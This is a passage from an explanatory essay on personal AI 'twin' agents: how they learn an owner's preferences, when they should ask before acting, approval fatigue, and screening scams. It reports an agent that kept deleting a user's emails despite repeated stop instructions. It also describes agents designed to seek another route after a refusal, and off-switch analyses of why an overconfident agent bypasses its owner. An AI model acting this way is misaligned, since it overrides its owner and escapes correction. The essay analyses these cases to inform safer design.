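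A search can only find what someone knows to look for, and the episode most relevant to the brother's request might be a quarrel over who would look after their mother, in which nobody mentioned money. Or there may be no relevant episode, because he has never asked Lena for a loan before.

### Training on the owner's writing

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller body of text, in this case Lena's, so that her opinions and turns of phrase become more probable. It usually needs far more text than a prompt does. Gwern plans to start his prototype with about a gigabyte, including more than a million chat messages and millions of words from his website. Few people have written that much, and he hopes to reduce the requirement once the method works.

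Models have trouble using preferences they learned in training, just as they do with facts. After training on an email in which Lena complains about living above a bar, the twin may be able to repeat the complaint but fail to infer that she would dislike a flat beside a nightclub. Gwern suggests having a model write paraphrases of each statement, questions and answers about it, and comments on what it means, then training the twin on those too. This seems sensible, but the twin would then learn partly from a model's interpretation of Lena, including its mistakes.

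A model can also lose old skills while it learns new material. Developers can largely prevent this by mixing some general text into the training data, which Gwern thinks might add as little as 5% to the cost. Fine-tuning can also have stranger side effects on a model's behaviour. Even if the training goes perfectly, Lena's writing is an incomplete guide to her wishes. The twin would learn from her emails that she accepts invitations warmly, but not that she dreads half of them.

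### Continual updating

A fine-tuned model stays as it is until somebody trains it again. Gwern would instead update it constantly with a technique called dynamic evaluation, which researchers commonly used with the language models of the 2010s. After each new piece of text *x*, the software checks how probable the model had considered it and adjusts the parameters *θ* to make it slightly more probable:

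θ ← θ + η ∇ log p(x | θ)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the text, the gradient ∇ is the direction in which to change the parameters, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If Lena rewrites her twin's draft to the dentist, the twin becomes a little more likely to write her version next time. Gwern estimates that learning this way takes at least three times as much computation as ordinary use, because the model has to make a prediction and then work out an adjustment, which takes about twice as much computation as the prediction.

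The method needs a steady supply of corrections, but Lena may leave a draft uncorrected either because it is right or because she is tired. If the software trains on every draft she approves, the twin learns from its own writing, including some mistakes that it treats as her preferences.

### What DAgger does and does not promise

Gwern is optimistic about corrections partly because of a 2010 result by Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), addresses a weakness of copying from recordings. Recordings of a good driver nearly always show the car in the middle of its lane. Once a program trained on them drifts towards the verge, it is in a situation they don't cover, so it is likely to make another mistake. Similarly, Lena's correspondence shows how she negotiates from positions she got herself into, but not how she would recover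 from a clumsy concession by her twin.

DAgger lets the learner act and asks the expert what she would have done in each situation the learner reached. It adds her answers to the data, trains again on everything, and repeats. Suppose a task has *T* steps and the learner makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each one. With plain copying, the total loss from its mistakes can grow in proportion to *εT*², because one mistake can spoil every later step. With DAgger, the bound is roughly *uεT*, where *u* is the most that a single mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. In a 20-message negotiation with *ε* = 1% and *u* = 1, *εT*² is 4 and *uεT* is 0.2.

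Gwern concludes that an agent which receives the right answer after each error need never make that error again, but the theorem guarantees only that average regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Regret is the difference between the learner's total error and that of the best fixed model of the same kind, chosen with hindsight. If no model of that kind can represent how Lena treats her brother, the twin can have zero regret and still treat him in ways she wouldn't. The *ε* in DAgger's bound is the error of that best model, and it may not be small.

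The bound is also weakest for mistakes that can't be undone, where Lena needs it most. *u* is small when she can repair a mistake in the next message, but she can't take back a signature on a lease. In that case *u* may be as large as the whole task, and the advantage over plain copying disappears. The original algorithm also needs the expert's answer for every situation the learner reaches, so Lena would still be doing the twin's work. Later versions need fewer answers. Because the comparison is with a fixed model, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the twin will keep up when Lena changes her mind.

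### Choosing what to ask

If the twin can ask only a few questions, it should ask the most informative ones. Gwern argues that recordings of ordinary days soon stop adding information, because people rarely do anything unusual. A lease renewal shows the twin only whether Lena accepted one price. Suppose the highest rent she would pay rather than move is between 1,400 and 2,000 euros. The twin could ask whether she would stay at 1,700, then at 1,550 or 1,850 depending on her answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so after six questions it is less than 10 euros wide.

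Most of what the twin needs to learn can't be placed on a single scale. For those subjects, Gwern suggests training several versions of the model on the same person and measuring the twin's uncertainty by how much the versions disagree. He also uses a prompt that makes a model draft many questions, write several possible answers to each, and then choose one question to ask. A question is worth asking Lena if the model can't predict her answer.

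This method depends on reliable answers. Lena may say that she would leave at 1,600 euros but then pay 1,650 when faced with packing up the flat. One wrong answer early in the halving sends the search into the wrong part of the range. Versions that share a base model may also all make the same wrong prediction about her, in which case they don't disagree and the twin doesn't ask her.

### What the fidelity studies found

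People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers often measure a copy against its owner's consistency. Park and colleagues had their participants answer the same questions again two weeks later. If people repeat their own answers 80% of the time and the twin matches their answers 68% of the time, its normalised accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. A score of 1 would mean that the twin matches a person's answers as often as the person repeats them.

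The first version of the study used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The simulations matched 68.85% of answers, while the participants repeated 81.25% of their own, which gave an average normalised accuracy of 0.85. Simulations given only a person's age, race, gender and political ideology scored 0.71.

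The researchers replaced those results in late 2026, when they rebuilt the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, the model behind Anthropic's Duet, and dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. On the same questions, the newer model was 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o.

| What the model had to go on | Answers matched | Divided by people's own consistency |
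|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Interview and survey answers, smaller fine-tuned model | 75.2% | 0.95 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

The fine-tuned model did best, although it is much smaller than Opus. But the researchers trained it on the participants' answers as a group, which taught it how people's descriptions of themselves translate into survey answers. They didn't train a separate model for each person, so the result doesn't test what Gwern proposes. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

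A larger test gave much worse results. It used Twin-2K-500, a dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the first twins built from these data reached 71.7% accuracy, or 87.7% of the participants' own consistency. The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that the dataset's experiments had found in people.

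For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. Their accuracy measure gives partial credit, so if a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Twins built from all 500 answers averaged 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, a model given no information about the person averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629.

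The extra information helped the twins tell people apart. The average correlation between twins and humans was 0.20 with the full record and 0.145 with demographics alone. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with an example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographics might predict 3 for both, while twins given the full record might predict 3 and 5. The ranking is then correct, but each prediction is still off by one point. A market researcher may find the ranking useful, but Lena gains little from it, because her twin has to predict how much she would pay to avoid haggling, not only that she hates it more than her neighbour does.

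The errors also followed a pattern. The twins' answers were closer to the uninformed model's than to their own humans'. The twins were more likely to say that people are fair and can be trusted, they tended to show knowledge their humans lacked, and they were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. A twin that is more trusting than Lena might give her landlord the benefit of the doubt when she wouldn't.

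### Opinions are easier to copy than choices

Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. They also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset, but none did better overall. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and some of the problems seem to have eased. When Park and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 a person's interview and survey answers, it agreed with that person 73% of the time and with an uninformed simulation 64%. This reverses the earlier finding, at least for questions on the General Social Survey.

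But the same model failed when money was at stake. The study's participants also played five economic games, deciding, for example, how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations given the interview and survey answers were off by 0.29 on average. Simulations given only demographic facts were off by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The fine-tuned model got the error down to 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

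So the two projects conflict less than their headline results suggest. The social survey covers opinions and circumstances that are often close to what people have already told the interviewer, whereas the games and many of the 19 new studies put people in situations they hadn't discussed. This explanation isn't certain, because the projects also used different measures and models. But it does fit *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested whether models could predict people's personality scores from their writing. Many models achieved a low average error by predicting scores close to the population average. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

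A working twin would have years of records of its owner's behaviour, whereas these simulations relied mostly on what people said about themselves in interviews and questionnaires. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that published research had not yet built twins from the mixed records that companies already collect. Park and colleagues suggest adding observed behaviour, and cite work that used records of people's everyday computer use to predict what they did later. The twin might therefore learn more about Lena's attitude to money from her bank statements than from two hours of conversation. So far, though, the evidence better supports letting a twin guess her opinions than letting it spend her money.

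### What an average hides

Normalised accuracy makes weak predictions look fairly good, because even guesses that use no information about the individual score well above zero. On 132 of the survey questions, Park and colleagues found that giving everyone the most common answer would match 57.2% of responses, while people repeated 78.8% of their own answers. Dividing 57.2% by 78.8% gives the most common answer a normalised score of about 0.73. Opus 5.5 with interviews and surveys matched 71.8% of responses on these questions, a normalised score of 0.91. However, this is only about two-thirds of the way from the 57.2% baseline to people's 78.8% consistency with themselves.

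Even a far better twin would make frequent mistakes. Suppose it makes 50 small choices a day and agrees with Lena on 98% of them. It will make about one mistake a day, and if the mistakes are independent, only about 36% of days (0.98⁵⁰) will pass without one. Most mistakes will be trivial, such as a lunch order she wouldn't have picked. But every choice has equal weight in the accuracy figure, so in a year of 18,250 choices, getting the lease wrong lowers it by less than 0.01 percentage points.

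Lena can't easily measure the twin's record on large decisions separately, because there are few of them. If it handled 30 in a row without a mistake, its true error rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a decade, few people make 30 decisions as large as signing a lease, and a survey about attitudes to government spending is a poor substitute.

### Is it a twin at all?

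Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, object to the word "twin". An engineer's digital twin of a turbine tracks quantities that sensors can measure, and nobody confuses it with the turbine. Calling a model of a person a "twin", they argue, gives it the credibility of engineering and leads people to trust it more than they should. They worry especially about bereaved families and about patients who can no longer speak for themselves.

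They ask for "strong similarity" rather than a perfect copy, since identical twins also differ, and they interpret the term in three ways. Similarity depends only on the system's outputs in the behaviourist reading, on what lies behind those outputs in the representational reading, and on conscious experience in the phenomenal reading. They conclude that current systems satisfy none of the three.

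Even the behaviourist reading, which seems the easiest to satisfy, doesn't quite describe what Lena needs. It requires that she, or people who know her, recognise the output as something she could have said and would endorse. Annoni and colleagues reject a stricter test, that the system give the exact answer she would have given, because people's answers vary with their mood and recent conversations, and because usually nobody could check. But the twin could send her brother a reply that sounds exactly like Lena and still promise him money she would have refused. On the lease, the twin needn't sound like her, as long as it correctly predicts which terms she would accept.

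Gwern's essay contains an answer to this objection, although he didn't write it as one. For practical purposes, he defines a person by their personality, values and preferences, not their memories or body. If a model captures those traits, he argues, its owner can trust it as much as she trusts herself. He also thinks a model can learn them, because the main differences between people may amount to only some thousands of bits, roughly what a few paragraphs of text take up on a computer.

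Some of the fidelity results fit that estimate. A fifth of an interview was nearly as useful as the whole, and Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well. But the results would be the same if the model couldn't use the remaining detail, and in both studies the copies were still far from matching the people. Gwern has described what would deserve to be called a twin, but the objection to calling existing systems twins still applies.

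He considers public benchmarks irrelevant, because only the owner can judge whether a twin understands her. He would follow a single twin over a long period and measure how often its owner endorses its decisions and how much she edits its drafts. This would at least measure Lena's own twin rather than the average one. But endorsement is a lenient test, because a person who has just read a sensible draft may talk herself into agreeing with it. Lena would learn more by writing down her own decision before she looked at the twin's, for a random sample of small choices and as many large ones as she could manage. She might still sometimes prefer the twin's decision when the two differed.

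## Whose wishes count, and when the twin should ask

A twin that copied its owner perfectly would copy his bad habits too. If he bets on football most evenings, the twin would predict that he will bet again tonight, and could place the bet before he picked up his phone. It would be imitating him accurately but might still harm him. Somebody has to decide what the twin should try to achieve for him, as well as how closely it should resemble him.

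### Four possible targets

The twin could aim at what its owner says he wants, what he does, what he would want on reflection, or what is good for him. These four agree on most errands but conflict on others. They agree on moving Lena's dental check-up, for example. She says she is happy to move it, she usually keeps her appointments, and on reflection she would be glad to have healthy teeth.

Suppose the gambler asks his twin to find him better odds. His betting history also suggests that he wants this. But on Sunday mornings, when he looks at his bank balance, he says he wishes he could stop, and stopping would also be good for him if he is betting the rent money. The twin doesn't have to guess what he wants on reflection, because he has said it himself.

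The problem is harder when a woman is losing her faith or thinking of leaving her marriage. In March she asks her twin to help her stay, perhaps by booking a weekend away with her husband, and in September she asks it to help her find a flat. The twin can learn little from her behaviour, since people often carry on as before long after they have begun to doubt. Asking what she would want after careful thought doesn't settle the matter either, because in March she would want help overcoming her doubts and in September she would want help acting on them. She is still trying to work out what would be good for her, and the twin is no better placed to know.

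Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, discusses a user who asks for tips on the best vape. An agent concerned only with his health might refuse, although vaping could be an improvement if he is giving up cigarettes. Erickson would let the agent answer and warn him of the risks, as an adviser would, and would have it refuse to help only with egregious acts, such as illegal ones. He suggests deciding which harms an agent should prevent by considering whether the harm is acute or chronic, how severe and likely it is, and whether it falls on other people. The vape request passes fairly easily because the harm is slow and falls mostly on the user. Helping a gambler get better odds looks worse if his children depend on the rent money he is betting. Erickson doesn't say how to weigh these considerations against one another, and he is writing about chatbots that give advice. A twin could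 also buy the vape or place the bet, which would make it more involved in the result.

The gambler's two wishes come from the same man at different times. Schrage's *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?* builds on the economist Thomas Schelling's description of self-control as a contest between a person's present and future selves. Schrage imagines a finance chief who clears seventeen recommendations from AI agents after midnight, approves nearly all of them and goes to bed. The approvals are his, but they may express only his wish for an empty queue. Schrage would have people write a charter for their agents in advance, when they are calm and away from temptation. In his example, the charter requires the agent to flag any contract renewal that costs over 5% more. When the same executive tells it at 11 p.m. to push one through, the agent records the conflict and shows it to him, without complying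 or refusing.

If the offer expires at midnight, though, waiting amounts to refusing it. People can also make bad decisions calmly, as the woman may have done when she promised to stay in her marriage. A short delay that the owner chose himself seems a better compromise. The gambler could decide on a Sunday that any bet over 50 euros must wait until the next morning, and repeal the rule on another Sunday. But a similar rule that made it slow and difficult to leave a marriage could trap somebody.

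### Against paternalism, and against plain obedience

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. One objection is that the twin may be wrong about what is good for Lena, especially where sensible people disagree. Another is that she has a claim to run her own life even when she runs it badly. She also might not notice the twin's paternalism if it simply left the cheaper flats out of her morning briefing. Gwern's rule against pressure that doesn't come from the owner would forbid this. It would let the twin enforce the gambler's own Sunday rule but not invent one for him.

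A twin that simply obeys Lena also causes problems, because it would act on her mistakes. She might type "accept" under the wrong message, or agree to the rent increase because she misread 120 euros a month as 12. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine that always does as people ask is not useful and may be unsafe. It adds that machines are sometimes wrong too, so people should not always accept a refusal.

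Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved a formal version of this in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. They compared a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants and acts on its best estimate. If the person sometimes gives orders that don't serve her own preferences, the second robot does better on average, but only by sometimes disobeying her. Its advantage eventually grows as her orders get worse.

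The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues also tested models that leave out something the person cares about. The robot then obeys less than it should and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. Suppose Lena's twin has a model that includes rents and commuting times but not the fact that her closest friend lives upstairs. When she tells it to accept 1,520 euros, the order looks like a mistake, and the twin may haggle until the landlord finds another tenant. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model did less damage because it made the robot more obedient, and the robot still did better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err towards obedience.

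For a twin, this supports following what the owner says, within limits she set herself. The twin should tell her when it thinks she is making a mistake, but it shouldn't replace her decision with its own view of what is good for her. It should refuse when the harm to someone else is serious. When she has said nothing, or what she said could mean two things, the twin has to choose between guessing and asking.

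### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed designing an agent around this uncertainty, in a setup now often called an assistance game. A human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on what the human values. Only the human knows what that is, so the robot starts with a range of possibilities and narrows it by watching what she does and says. Because they share the reward, both have a reason to help the robot learn her values.

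An assistance game differs from imitation in two ways. First, a robot that learns by imitation could watch someone make coffee every morning, conclude that coffee is valuable and want some for itself. In an assistance game, it learns that *she* wants coffee, and its objective is still to help her. Second, imitation relies on watching people go about their lives, and people are poor teachers when they aren't trying to teach. Someone who makes coffee efficiently, for example, never shows the robot where she keeps the spare beans.

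Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a woman and a robot make office supplies. She can make two items, while the robot can make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of either one. A paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48, so on her own she would make two paperclips. The robot knows that the two values add up to 1 and initially considers every split equally likely. If it sees her make two paperclips and assumes she is simply making what is worth most to her, it will estimate a paperclip's value at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If the robot instead expects her to teach it, she can make one of each, which loses her 0.04 in value but signals that she hardly minds which she gets. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. Lena could similarly tell her twin that she only narrowly prefers to stay in her flat. The twin might never infer this from her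 having stayed there for years.

The human in an assistance game knows her own values, and they never change. But Lena hasn't decided what she wants from the lease, and the woman who is leaving her marriage has completely changed her mind about what she wants. The game can represent the twin's uncertainty about Lena but not Lena's uncertainty about herself. When her twin asks whether she wants to stay, she may have to form a preference to answer, and the wording of the question could influence that preference.

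### Why an uncertain twin accepts correction

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used the same idea to explain why an agent might let someone stop it. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or announce its plan and wait, in which case the human either permits the plan or switches the robot off. Let *U* be the value of the action to her, which the robot doesn't know, and let π(*U*) be the probability that she permits an action of that value. The robot's incentive to wait is

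Δ = E[π(*U*) *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. The first term is what it expects from waiting, and the second is what it expects from the better of acting and doing nothing.

Suppose Lena's twin thinks there is a 60% chance that accepting the landlord's offer today would be worth 1,000 euros to her, and a 40% chance that it would cost her 800. Accepting is worth 280 euros on average (600 − 320). If the twin asks first and Lena always answers correctly, she permits the good deal and blocks the bad one, so asking is worth 600 euros on average. The difference of 320 euros is the average loss she prevents. If the twin is 99% confident that the deal is good, the advantage of asking shrinks to 8 euros, and it reaches zero only when the twin is certain.

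The twin's incentive to ask can disappear sooner if Lena makes mistakes. At 99% confidence, accepting is worth 982 euros. If she would wrongly turn down a good deal 2% of the time, asking is worth about 970, so the twin does better to go ahead without her. Sometimes this is the right result. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an agent that wrongly believes it understands its owner has the same incentive to bypass her as one that does understand her. The original result assumed particular patterns of belief and human error, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended it to any pattern.

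The game also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself. Lena's twin has another source in its context record. The argument also describes an ideal agent that calculates expected values. A language model has no such calculation built in, so the argument is a guide to what a designer should aim for, not a prediction of how existing products will behave.

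### When a question is worth its cost

In the off-switch game, asking is free. In real life it interrupts the owner. Let *p* be the probability that Lena would approve of an action, *L* the loss if the twin goes ahead and she wouldn't have, and *c* the cost of asking. Acting without asking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. Asking costs *c* but, if she answers correctly, prevents that loss. So the twin should ask when

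(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

Suppose the twin is 95% sure in every case and a question costs Lena 2 euros' worth of time and attention. A mistake might cost her 20 euros in trouble for a dentist's appointment, 300 euros for a hotel booking she can't cancel, and 3,000 euros, or about two months' rent, for a lease. The last column shows how sure the twin would have to be to justify acting without asking.

| Decision | Loss if wrong | Expected loss at 95% | Best choice | Confidence needed to act alone |
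|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | €20 | €1 | Act | 90% |
| Hotel | €300 | €15 | Ask | 99.3% |
| Lease | €3,000 | €150 | Ask | 99.93% |

The probability has to cover the whole job. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), former OpenAI engineer Shyamal Anadkat says that a system that gets 95% of individual steps right becomes chaotic over 20 steps.

Some losses also have no sensible price. A wrong answer to Lena's brother might cost 2,000 euros or end the relationship, and her twin would be foolish to put a figure on the relationship just to avoid asking her. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant who builds AI systems for executives, told Goldman about a client who wanted to automate his letters to investors. The AI wrote good drafts but couldn't tell when an investor was losing interest, so a person still had to decide whether to send them.

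Gwern thinks a twin should usually ask its owner when it is unsure what the owner wants. He expects the questions to dwindle to a few hard ones a day as the twin learns from the answers. He considers every interruption a burden, but thinks a twin that never asks is misaligned, badly calibrated or incompetent. His plan depends on the owner continuing to think about the questions.

### When the owner stops reading

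People often approve things without reading them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from the early 2010s which found that few people paid attention to the permission screens of new apps or understood them, and that people tended to accept consent notices that looked familiar. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said they became less careful with their AI agents over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry.

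Let *r* be the share of wrong proposals that Lena waves through. A question now prevents the loss only when she catches the mistake, so the condition for asking becomes

(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*L* > *c*

For the hotel booking, the expected loss was 15 euros. If Lena approves 90% of wrong proposals, asking her prevents only 1.50 euros of that loss and costs 2 euros. But booking without asking still carries the full expected loss, so the twin shouldn't simply book the hotel. It could leave the booking undone, find a room that Lena can cancel, or ask in a way that makes her think, for example by having her choose between two dates.

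Anthropic has measured something close to *r* in its programming agent, Claude Code, which can ask permission before it runs commands. According to a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If Lena behaved like these testers, a question about the hotel would prevent an expected loss of 2.55 euros at the start of the day and 0.75 euros at the end, so it would be worth asking only at the start. Each unnecessary question also makes later ones less useful.

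Lena would probably do better than that, because a hotel booking is much easier to understand than a line of code. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, since it was replacing human approval with an automated check as the default. That check caught 89% of the same commands. But it was designed to flag commands that would be dangerous in general, and no general check can determine whether Lena wants to spend a weekend in Lisbon.

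*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often automatic approval does harm.

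Asking fewer, larger questions may help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but approve nearly all of its individual prompts. They may read plans more carefully, or the plans may be worse. Lena could approve a plan for the lease, such as offering 1,450 euros and going no higher than 1,500, and then leave the emails to the twin. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents, which noted that permission given in advance may not fit what happens later. If the landlord offers a two-year lease at 1,480 euros, the plan allows the twin to accept because it limits only the rent.

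Alternatively, the twin could ask only when the risk is high. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared the ways agents seek approval and found that this was the only one whose proponents claimed both good security and little user fatigue, and the only one that no product had adopted. The twin also has to respect a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents are designed to look for another route after a user says no. If Lena turns down a hotel because she doesn't want to travel, her twin shouldn't come back with a cheaper one.

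### What overconfidence does

A careless owner can also make the twin overconfident. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though it acknowledges that most of these are probably for safe, routine commands. A user would approve 97% of an agent's proposals if 97% were good and she approved only those, but also if 80% were good and she approved those plus 85% of the bad ones. A twin that learned from Lena's approvals couldn't tell these situations apart, and might set *p* at 0.97 when it should be 0.80. With 50 euros at stake, it would then calculate an expected loss of 1.50 euros instead of 10, and go ahead.

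Such errors are also hard to discover, because the twin acts without asking when its estimate of *p* is highest. If that estimate is far too high, the twin still doesn't ask, so it receives no correction. Too little confidence is usually less harmful, but it makes the twin ask more questions, which leads the person to give more careless answers. In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty. An overconfident robot was hard to correct, and an underconfident one got little done.

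An agent is well calibrated if it is right about 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. Gwern says that larger language models are better calibrated in general, which is encouraging, but only Lena can say whether her twin was right about her. The fidelity studies don't show whether a twin is well calibrated either, since a simulation that matches most of a person's answers may still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong.

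Nobody could check the twin's calibration on large decisions, because Lena will never make enough of them to show whether it is right 99.93% of the time, the confidence it would need to sign a lease alone. A designer could instead cap *p*, whatever the twin estimates. With a cap of 98% and questions that cost 2 euros, the twin would ask about any decision that could cost Lena more than 100 euros. This rule is crude, and it still relies on the twin to judge how much is at stake, but that is usually easier than judging what Lena would want.

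### The deleted emails

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an AI agent running on her own Mac mini, to look through her inbox and suggest what to delete or archive. She added, "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison 2026). It began deleting emails anyway. Over the next few minutes she asked what it was doing, told it not to, and finally typed "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Goldman reports that it deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the number of deleted emails in the hundreds.

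Yue had tried the same procedure for weeks on a small test inbox, and she said its success had made her overconfident. She thought the failure happened because her real inbox overfilled the context window, and the software lost her instruction when it condensed the earlier text, a step called compaction. She wasn't entirely sure, because she had removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one.

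Later experiments make her explanation plausible. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) recreated the situation with nearly the same instruction. The agent obeyed it at first, but after compaction, when the user asked it to continue, it deleted 10 emails without approval. *Governance Decay* (2026) found similar violations in seven model families and with four compaction methods. Compaction seems most likely to drop the instructions that restrict an agent. In real programming sessions, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. It also found that forcing compaction barely changed the scores of models with very large context windows on standard tasks, so a developer who looked only at those scores could miss the problem.

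The asking rule is therefore no use if it exists only in the twin's context window. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes extracting such instructions and storing them separately from the summary. This should help, but the model still has to obey them. A safer design would put the rule in the software that carries out the twin's actions, so that the software can't delete an email or sign a lease without a record of Lena's approval. Yue could only try to stop her agent by sending it more messages from her phone. Lena would also need a stop button that cuts off the twin's access to her inbox.

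## Screening what reaches the owner, and attacks on the screen

A twin with access to Lena's inbox can also decide how much of it she sees. Suppose an email arrives in her landlord's name, saying he has changed banks and asking her to pay next month's rent into a new account. Fraudsters often send emails like this, but landlords sometimes change banks.

### From the inbox to Lena

The twin would first check the sender. Mail servers record the domain a message came from, which exposes a crude forgery but not a thief who has broken into the landlord's real account. So the twin would also compare the email with its context record. If the landlord has written short, unpunctuated messages for four years, the twin would have reason to doubt a formal letter.

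Next, the twin would judge what the sender wants and what would happen if Lena complied. She might lose an afternoon to a fake message about the dentist, but she would probably never recover a month's rent sent to a thief. The twin could then pass the email on unchanged, attach a warning, summarise it, delay it or block it. Here it should show her the email with a warning and suggest that she ring the landlord on the number she already has, since any number in the email could be a thief's.

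Her brother's request for 2,000 euros is harder to screen, because criminals who impersonate relatives send much the same message. The twin may recognise his turns of phrase, but a thief who had broken into his account could copy those from his old emails. If the twin blocks a message her brother really wrote, Lena will never know that he asked.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note on what the organisation calls "angels-on-the-shoulder", proposes a gentler kind of protection. One of its designs monitors a person's mail, chats, documents and phone, and steps in when she is about to do something she may regret. It looks for financial, legal and personal risks, and for signs that she is tired or in a hurry. Depending on the danger, it does nothing, shows a small visual cue, asks a question, gives an explicit warning or, optionally, alerts someone she trusts.

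With this design, Lena would read the landlord's email unaltered and see the warning when she tried to change the account number. Nothing is hidden from her, but the warning comes late. If she has already spent an hour writing to a convincing fraudster, she may not want to hear it. Forethought also expects people to find such a system annoying until it is very reliable.

### What people are up against

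Gwern already struggles to spot text written by AI and increasingly ignores emails from strangers. He worries most about fakes that support one another, and cites someone who posed as a whistleblower from a food-delivery company and backed up a viral Reddit post with AI-generated evidence. Checking a story against a second source doesn't help if the same person faked both.

The best experimental evidence concerns persuasion rather than fraud. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British political questions by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The researchers measured how far each person's agreement with a policy moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral. The strongest human group in the first study was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions,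 who chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and earned more if they persuaded more. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI did.

The same team also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

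The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People were also poor at noticing false claims. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up was only 0.05.

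This suggests that the twin would be more useful if it picked the few important claims out of many and checked whether they were true than if it blocked messages. The participants apparently couldn't do this themselves. Nobody has tested whether it would work, since the researchers shortened the AI's messages at the source. Blocking persuasive messages would also keep good arguments from Lena. The charity appeal was honest, and she might have wanted to give.

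The participants were paid volunteers who talked for about 14 minutes. Among those Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the team could detect no effect on a new decision to donate. This fading is less reassuring about scams, because a fraudster only needs Lena to believe him until the payment goes through.

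### Ninety-nine scams and ninety-nine real messages

Suppose Lena receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are scams. Her twin catches 99% of the scams and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else.

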